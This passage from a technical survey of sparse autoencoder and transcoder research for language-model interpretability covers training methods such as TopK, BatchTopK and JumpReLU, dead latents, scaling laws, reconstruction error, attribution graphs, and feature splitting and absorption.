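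Another side effect was that some latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072, or about 80 latents, but because they are active so often, they can still make up a good part of what a reader sees. Gated SAEs had fewer of these latents.

### Fixing the number of active latents

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a simpler rule from 2013 called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the squared error, with no penalty to cause shrinkage, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k.

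"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested for shrinkage by holding the active latents and their directions fixed and searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's for the L1-trained autoencoders, but not for TopK. TopK also reconstructed activations better than plain ReLU at the same L0, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

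TopK uses exactly k latents on every token, though, whether the token is a comma or a technical term in a proof. The trained dictionary also depends on the k used in training. When Gao's team kept many more latents than k after training, reconstruction got substantially worse. Training with two values of k at once largely prevented this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaced TopK's limit of k values per token with a limit shared across a batch. In a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values overall. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with values 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the other with 0.9 and 0.5. TopK keeps two values from each token, while BatchTopK keeps all four from the first token and none from the second.

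This makes a token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would be awkward when interpreting a single text. After training, Bussmann and his coauthors therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. They compute it by taking the smallest value kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. The trained autoencoder is then a JumpReLU SAE in which every latent has the same threshold.

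With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level but preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16, the sparsest setting.

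It isn't clear which of these methods is best. Each comparison comes from a team that proposed one of them, and Neel Nanda is a coauthor of three of the four papers. The DeepMind team called JumpReLU only a "mild improvement" on existing methods. The larger gain came from replacing the plain ReLU and L1 penalty with any rule that selects latents without shrinking them.

### Why latents die

A latent gets no training signal from tokens on which it is inactive. It adds f × d to the reconstruction, where f is its activation and d is its decoder direction. If f is zero, a small change to d doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the gradient for d is zero. Its encoder weights get no gradient either, because ReLU is flat below zero. TopK has the same effect on a latent that is positive but not among the k largest.

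A latent that is active on some tokens can still learn from those, but one that is inactive on *all* tokens gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. It can become active again only by chance, for instance if changes to the rest of the autoencoder shift its input above the threshold. The L1 penalty makes the problem worse because it pushes a latent's value down whenever the latent is active and never pushes it up.

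When Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of two million latents on GPT-2 Small without measures to keep latents active, up to 90% of the latents were dead, meaning they had not activated in 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up computing time, leave the dictionary effectively much smaller than its nominal size, and make comparisons between dictionaries of different widths misleading.

### Bringing latents back

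The earliest remedy for dead latents was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023. Periodically during training, it gives dead latents new weights aimed at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. This helped in their small dictionaries but worked less well in larger ones. Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), reported in January that very large autoencoders could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling.

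The same note proposed ghost gradients. The idea is to give dead latents a gradient by asking them to predict whatever the live ones have missed:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the remaining error, x − x̂.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, replacing ReLU with an exponential function. The exponential is always positive and always rising, so even a very negative input gets a gradient.
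3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of the remaining error.
4. Compute the squared difference between the scaled output and the remaining error, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The scaling in step 3 makes the dead latents' output always too small, so training tends to increase it. This raises their inputs until they become active again. Anthropic found that few latents, and often none, stayed dead. The method roughly doubled the computation, but that can still be worthwhile if half of a dictionary would otherwise be dead.

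A later Anthropic post on the Transformer Circuits Thread complicated this explanation by describing a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. When the team fixed it, the training loss got worse. In March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw much benefit from several of its earlier improvements.

Anthropic's new recipe, published in April, starts each latent's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction and raises λ from zero over the first 5% of training. It multiplies each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which serves the same purpose as holding the directions at length 1. With this setup fewer than 1% of latents died, so the team dropped resampling and ghost gradients. The team still listed shrinkage as something to improve.

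Gao's team kept the basic idea behind ghost gradients but made it cheaper. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, works as follows:

1. Mark the latents that have not activated in the last 10 million tokens.
2. On each token, take the 512 or so marked latents with the highest values before selection.
3. Use only these to reconstruct the remaining error e = x − x̂, giving ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, multiplied by a small number such as 1/32.

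The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated the values the loss needs. Together with matching encoder and decoder directions at the start of training, it left 7% of latents dead in a dictionary of 16 million. JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B also had few dead latents, without an auxiliary loss or resampling.

### What a larger dictionary buys

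The 16-million-latent dictionary was for GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's leading model, and Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens. They also trained a range of smaller ones to see how the error depends on the number of latents n and the number of active latents k. For the share of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained, they fitted

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

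The first term gets smaller as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million, and the error never falls below 0.20, however large the dictionary. With k = 128, the errors are 0.34 and 0.23, and the lower limit is 0.18.

So adding latents helps more when more of them can be active at once. Gao and colleagues were unsure what the floor represents, but it could be noise in the activations or structure that a sparse sum can't capture. The formula applies only when k is far below the number of dimensions, because reconstruction is trivial otherwise.

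Reducing the error along this curve takes a lot of computation. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for the error to settle grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary 128 times as large therefore needs about 23 times as many tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to latents times tokens, so it grows about 3,000-fold, while the error falls from 0.42 to 0.30. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

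A low error doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features, so Gao's team ran other tests. For each of 61 labeled classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the label. They also removed latents and measured how many output tokens each removal affected, on the theory that removing a real feature should affect only a few. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests.

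Raising k improved both of these results up to a point, but it made latents harder to describe with simple patterns of tokens. At k = 512, in a model with only 768 dimensions, the improvements reversed. The team also acknowledged that many of the latents' randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, still didn't fit a single meaning.

### Thirty-four million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a large-scale study, a few weeks before OpenAI's. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using the April recipe with ReLU and the L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

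| Latents | Share dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many in use. The recipe had left fewer than 1% of latents unused in earlier tests, but it left a much larger share unused at this size on this model.

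Templeton and colleagues fitted their own scaling laws to decide how to allocate their compute. Training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and as compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They had no direct measure of quality, so they used the loss as a proxy, though they had "little confidence that it is optimal."

The study is best known for its individual latents. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and to photographs of it, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 of this latent's activations matched the description. Strong activations matched closely, while weak ones were often for other landmarks or similar bridges.

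Another latent responds to mistakes in code. It activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on calls with invalid input.

The team tested what such latents do by steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Turning up the code-error latent on a correct program made the model invent an error message, and turning it far down on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the bug. A third latent responds to functions that add. When the team turned it up on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns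 a sum.

As with the Arabic latent of 2023, these effects are better evidence than a matching description. But the experiments set latents to values that ordinary text never produces, such as ten times the maximum or, in the code experiment, minus five times the maximum, even though a ReLU latent can't be negative. The experiments show that the model's later layers respond sensibly to these directions, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at ordinary strengths.

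The team had picked these latents because they were easy to interpret, so it also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. The latents had higher automated interpretability scores on average. Most latents also did not just copy a neuron. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

Templeton and colleagues found it harder to tell whether a latent activates *every* time its concept appears, because they had no good way to collect unbiased examples of an abstract concept, and a latent might stand for something narrower than its label. They also found latents for deception and power-seeking but warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent the concept of lying when it isn't lying itself.

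### Training practice in 2026

Later work has mostly produced many moderately sized dictionaries instead of a single enormous one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, covers three models from the company's Qwen3 family. Each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, so the millions in the title are a total across dictionaries. The dictionaries for the smallest model alone, one of each size at each of 84 sites, have almost seven million latents in total.

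He and colleagues chose JumpReLU, with a target of 80 or 160 active latents. Doubling the target had little effect on explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. On the outputs of attention layers, larger dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently than smaller ones. The team suspected that the larger dictionaries were splitting stable features into less consistent fragments, but didn't test this.

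BatchTopK is the other common choice. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long features stay active across a text, uses it for every dictionary. Because it is also the default in SAEBench, Naihin and Stambler used it in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) when testing a different part of the design, the encoder's dot product.

Each latent's score comes from a dot product, so it depends on the activation's length as well as its direction. If two activations point the same way but one is twice as long, the longer one gets twice the score on every latent (ignoring the biases). Yet the two have almost the same effect on the model, because most modern transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when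 they swapped the lengths. Under BatchTopK, long activations can also take up much of the batch's budget of active latents.

They replaced the dot product with

score = eᵇ × ‖x‖ᵃ × cos(x, w) + bias

where x is the activation after subtracting the decoder's offset, w is the latent's encoder direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. With a = 0, only direction counts. With a = 1, the score is the ordinary dot product, up to a constant factor. Training chooses a and b. On Qwen3-8B, a single shared a settled at about 0.26. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none was above 0.5.

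Explained variance was 0.77 with either encoder, but the latents differed. For each of eight labeled classification datasets, Naihin and Stambler picked the single latent from each dictionary that best predicted the labels. Average accuracy was 67% for the standard encoder and 81% for the cosine version. The standard encoder's latents that had no close match in the cosine dictionary activated 22 times as much on the longest quarter of activation vectors as on the shortest.

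The cosine version was worse at detecting sentiment, where length may carry useful information. It did no better on automated interpretability, where only about a fifth of each encoder's latents passed the test. A latent can apparently be much better at detecting a chosen concept without being easier to describe.

Both encoders used AuxK, and neither had dead latents at the end of the main runs, which each used 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens. But in another test in the paper, of whether the standard encoder just needed a larger dictionary, 77% of its latents were dead, and tripling the dictionary's size raised the share to 89%. A variant of the cosine encoder that left the length of w free had 93% dead latents in a deep layer after 50 million tokens, because the loss did not constrain that length.

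## What the reconstruction leaves out, 2024 to 2026

The training methods of 2024 made dictionaries larger and more accurate, but no dictionary reconstructs a language model's activations exactly. Any explanation that relies on a dictionary will also lack whatever the dictionary leaves out, and the usual score can make that part look tiny.

Suppose a model has a next-token loss of 2.0. Zeroing the activations at one layer raises the loss to 12.0, while replacing them with their reconstruction raises it to 2.2. Loss recovered is then (2.2 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0), or 98%. But a loss of 12.0 is worse than the 10.8 from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, so even guessing would score 12%.

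A 0.2 rise in loss is large for a language model, because loss falls slowly as models get bigger. On the Pile, Pythia-410M's loss is roughly 0.3 higher than that of Pythia-2.8B, which has about seven times as many parameters.

Gao and colleagues asked how much training compute a model would need to match the loss of a model running on reconstructed activations. Their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 had a loss recovered of 98.2%, but when its reconstructions replaced the activations at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

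### Comparing the errors with random ones

Loss recovered is also based only on the probability of the token that came next, so a reconstruction that leaves that probability unchanged gets a perfect score even if it rearranges all the others. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution has moved.

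He wanted to know whether a dictionary's errors do more damage than their size would suggest. Using existing dictionaries for GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text, he replaced each activation x in two ways:

1. with its reconstruction x̂
2. with x plus a random vector of the same length as the error, x − x̂

The reconstruction and the random vector are equally far from x, but in the residual stream, replacing x with the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

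Rescaling the activation x to the length of its reconstruction x̂, without changing its direction, had almost no effect, so shrinkage doesn't explain the gap. Errors adding up across tokens don't fully explain it either, since the gap was still more than twofold when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token.

Gurnee suggested that random vectors might be an unfair comparison. If a model uses only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, half of a random error's squared length falls where it does no harm. One commenter argued that the result could be a good sign. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to every direction the model reads, so it changes each reading slightly, and the model may filter out these small changes, while an error along a real feature direction changes a few readings a lot. Gurnee replied that this should make nearly every reconstruction worse than random, but many were about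 average and others were very bad.

Later work supports the concern about the comparison. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies in which the gap disappeared when the direction of the random error was the difference between two real activations. Dictionary errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other errors in directions along which activations vary. This makes them less strange than Gurnee's title suggests, but still harmful.

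### How much of the error is predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark looked for structure in the error itself. They used published dictionaries for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ = Bx + remainder

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

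To see why this might work, suppose a dictionary has no latent for some direction that is perpendicular to everything it has learned. The error then contains the whole component of x along that direction, which a matrix can calculate exactly from x. If B predicts much of the error, the dictionary may be missing entire directions.

B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. It did more than undo shrinkage, which would have made its predictions point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

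At a fixed L0, larger dictionaries had a smaller predictable part of the error, but the remainder stayed about the same size in the middle layers and shrank only slightly in some others. A small dictionary's error on a token was also a good guide to a larger dictionary's error on the same token. If these trends continue, adding latents will never remove the remainder, which would fit the error floor in Gao and colleagues' scaling formula.

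The team then trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the remainder, whose latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small and come from a single starting dictionary, so they are only weak evidence that the remainder contains fewer unlearned features.

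The remainder still affects the language model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the damage to those predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Missing information may not account for all of the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a dictionary fixed and retrained the language model around it, which removed 30% to 55% of that increase. Later layers can apparently learn to make better use of an imperfect reconstruction, but the retrained model is slightly different from the one researchers set out to explain.

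### Rare concepts, weak encoders and dense directions

The error may come from rarer concepts that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. If so, larger dictionaries trained on more text should reduce the error, and new latents trained on what is left should be readable. This explanation fits the predictable part of the error, which shrinks as dictionaries grow, much better than it fits the rest. Gurnee found no correlation between how common a token is and how bad its reconstruction is, but this doesn't rule out rare concepts, since they can occur on common tokens.

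Alternatively, the dictionary may have the right directions but its encoder may pick the wrong combination of them. As the three-arrow example showed, a single round of dot products can miss a concept that a search would find. To test this, Engels, Smith and Tegmark froze the decoders and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search similar to matching pursuit, using the same number of active latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the remainder almost unchanged.

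So a better encoder alone doesn't help much, though training had fitted these directions to the original, weaker encoder. A stricter test would also use the search during training, so that the directions could adapt to it.

Some information may also be present on nearly every token, which a sparse code handles badly. Gurnee gives the example of a token's position in the text, which takes up about 20 dimensions in GPT-2 small, so an accurate reconstruction would need about 20 active latents on every token for position alone. Engels suspects that such dense features account for some of the directions that dictionaries consistently miss. Researchers could test this by giving the autoencoder a small extra channel without a sparsity limit. If dense features are the cause, most of the predictable error should disappear.

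### Concepts that form circles

The remaining explanation is that some concepts aren't single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, extended the definition of a feature to several dimensions. They count a two-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be two one-dimensional features if they varied independently. A circle can't be split this way, because knowing one coordinate tells you a lot about the other.

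Sparse autoencoders can represent a circle only by dividing it among several latents. Suppose activations lie anywhere on a circle, and the dictionary covers it with evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time. With 7 latents, the reconstruction misses about 6.5% of the squared length. With 14, it misses 1.7%, and each further doubling cuts the error about fourfold. Two neighboring latents could reconstruct any point between them exactly, but this requires a second active latent.

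A circle alone can't easily explain an error that stays constant as the dictionary grows, unless the larger dictionary uses its new latents for something other than the circle. Curved surfaces with more dimensions are a better candidate, because they need many more latents for the same accuracy.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for such features by grouping the latents of existing dictionaries by how similar their directions were, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, they found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They also found the days and months in Mistral 7B.

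They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the one for the new starting day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did, so the models evidently use the plane that contains the circle. But the researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their search had missed them.

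A circle also doesn't have to be continuous. Engels, Michaud and colleagues noticed that phrases like "very early on Monday" move the activation toward Sunday, which could mean that the space between two days represents the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* on several models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as times of day did.

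They also gave the model prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday halfway toward the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far along a direction they had derived from "early" and "late" phrases changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as positions between the weekdays.

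Web text didn't fill the gaps between the days either. The text before a weekday shifted all seven days' activations together, and once Gupta and her coauthors subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days mostly moved the activation toward the center of the circle instead of around it.

A dictionary can reconstruct seven fixed points, one for each weekday, with seven latents, so the curve adds no reconstruction error. Moving inward from a point only lowers its latent's value. The weekday circle, the best-known example of a multi-dimensional feature, is therefore probably not something that sparse autoencoders must leave out. A concept that varies continuously, such as color, would be a better test, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

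### Imitating a computation

A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP's output shows which directions the MLP wrote to the residual stream, but not how it calculated them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with the transcoder. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input x and learns to make its own output ŷ match the MLP's:

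loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ × (sparsity term)

Each latent now has one direction that it reads from the residual stream and another that it writes back. Suppose latent A in an early layer has value f and writes direction d, and latent B in a later layer reads direction w. Ignoring the model's rescaling between layers, A directly adds f × (w · d) to B's input. Researchers can therefore follow a calculation from one latent to the next without going through the MLP's neurons. This formula leaves out what attention carries between tokens, which researchers have to handle separately.

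A skip transcoder adds a matrix W_skip that maps the input directly to the output. This matrix models the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents don't have to.

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If f at layer i is the vector of latent values there, the prediction for layer j is

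ŷ at layer j = sum over all layers i ≤ j of (W_dec from i to j) × (f at layer i)

Training minimizes the squared error over all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten chains of similar latents. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a path through seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into latents in the first layer. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

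The simpler picture may be wrong, though. If the model does strengthen "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the cross-layer transcoder hides this. The post *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* shows that a transcoder can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produced them. It tested a small logical model whose calculation the researchers already knew. The transcoder replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same results, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so.

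### Errors in an attribution graph

Ameisen and her coauthors used their transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at its next token on one particular prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns (which tokens each token draws information from) and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction, then add the prediction error back so that the total exactly matches the original.
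3. Keep the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors fixed. The input to each latent is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.
4. Draw a node for each active latent, each input token, each error and each likely output token, with connections that show the size of each contribution.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to latents that favor those words' first letters, and these led to the answer.

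Adding error nodes makes the graph's output match the model's exactly on the prompt being studied, but it doesn't explain the errors. An error node contributes to later latents but has no inputs of its own, so nobody can trace where its contribution came from.

Small gaps compound over several steps. If errors supply 20% of the input to every node, 80% of the influence is still traceable one step back from the output, 64% after two steps, and 41% after four.

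Real graphs show a similar pattern. On one representative prompt, the cross-layer graph accounted for 80% of the inputs to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With ordinary transcoders, the figures were 78% and 37%. Cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths, which probably explains much of the gap between 61% and 37%.

In the worst cases, the errors hide the part that researchers want to understand. The team disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognized the request. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. This is a serious weakness for safety work because unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

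The researchers also checked their graphs by changing latents in both the original model and the version used to build the graph, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for a short stretch of a calculation than for a long one.

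### Reconstruction figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%, even with 235 active per token. That is close to the 23% that Naihin and Stambler's dictionaries left unexplained, though their dictionaries reconstructed activations instead of predicting MLP outputs.

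The reconstructions had an error of 11.5%, but errors can build up as each layer passes them to the next. When every MLP in the 18-layer model ran on reconstructions at once, without the corrections that attribution graphs use, the model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

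*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection, which has JumpReLU autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It succeeds Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope (2024), which contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. The new dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. Only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

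Larger dictionaries and more active latents improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. Skip connections also lowered the reconstruction error at the same L0. Unexplained variance was roughly the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss the most, presumably because that stream carries the results of all the earlier layers. The open problems McDougall and colleagues list still include how much sparse autoencoders miss and how much that matters in practice.

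He et al. found a different pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, where dictionaries for attention outputs damaged predictions the most. The two teams measured attention at different points, before its final matrix in Gemma and after it in Qwen, which may explain some of the disagreement. In Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP outputs also preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, much less in the next few, and gradually more after that.

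## When one concept is split or hidden in the dictionary, 2023 to 2026

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents and still divide concepts in misleading ways. Training rewards accuracy and sparsity, and a wrong set of latents can score better on them than the right set.

### Narrower latents in larger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had already seen larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which researchers call splitting. One of their dictionaries had a single latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

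Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Someone who finds both loses no information. To detect such splits, the researchers trained probes that could use only a few latents. If allowing one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of the split.

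The dictionary can also lack a latent for the general concept. If a dictionary has latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, a search for "punctuation" will fail even if the model uses that concept. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a worse outcome in GPT-2 Small, where features with only two possible values split into many latents that had no clear interpretation.

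Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the sparsity penalty might produce some of these narrow latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents, one for each color and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no additional information.

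To see what larger dictionaries add, they moved latents from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 Small into a smaller one. Adding a latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary. Adding a more similar latent usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

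They also trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. It used about four latents to rebuild each direction. The dictionary's latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

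Leask and his coauthors concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised choosing a size to suit the task. Their evidence for incompleteness is strong, but I find their evidence about indivisibility weaker, because the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A model could also use a separate Einstein direction that happens to lie close to its directions for science and fame.

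### How absorption lowers the loss

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which leaves pieces that a reader can find. In absorption, the general latent looks correct on most examples but fails to activate on certain cases, where a more specific latent activates instead.

Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, where a represents "starts with S" and b represents the word "short". The parent concept, a, is present on 25% of tokens. The child concept, b, is present on 5%, always together with a. Each has a strength of 1 when present, so the activation for "short" is a + b.

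A dictionary can store a and b, or it can store a and a + b. The direction a + b becomes (a + b)/√2 when scaled to length 1, so its latent's value must be √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct a + b.

| Directions stored | Latents active on "short" | Average L0 | Average sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Both, at 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | Only the second, at 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

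Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so any sparsity penalty favors the second. TopK has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent.

The encoder can easily do this. If the parent latent's encoder row is a − b, its dot product with a is 1 and its dot product with a + b is 0. The latent therefore detects words that start with S, except "short". Its decoder direction is still a, so inspecting that direction would not reveal that the latent misses "short".

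Chanin and his coauthors confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one feature (the child) occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped activating when the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became a mixture of the two features' directions.

### Missing first letters

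They then looked for absorption in real dictionaries, using a spelling task because its labels are exact. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word being spelled. Next, they searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latents that best matched each probe.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

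Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the probe's direction out of it. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the latent for the whole word.

To measure how often this happens, they used the following procedure:

1. Find the latents that track a letter, including any splits.
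2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect points partly along the probe's direction and has a much larger effect than any other latent.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. Chanin and his coauthors found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, though theoretical work from 2026 suggests that parent features lost to absorption can reappear in even larger ones.

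This procedure probably undercounts, because it misses cases where several latents share the parent's role or the parent is only weakened. It also fails after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it to later layers by measuring each latent's contribution along the probe's direction, without removing anything.

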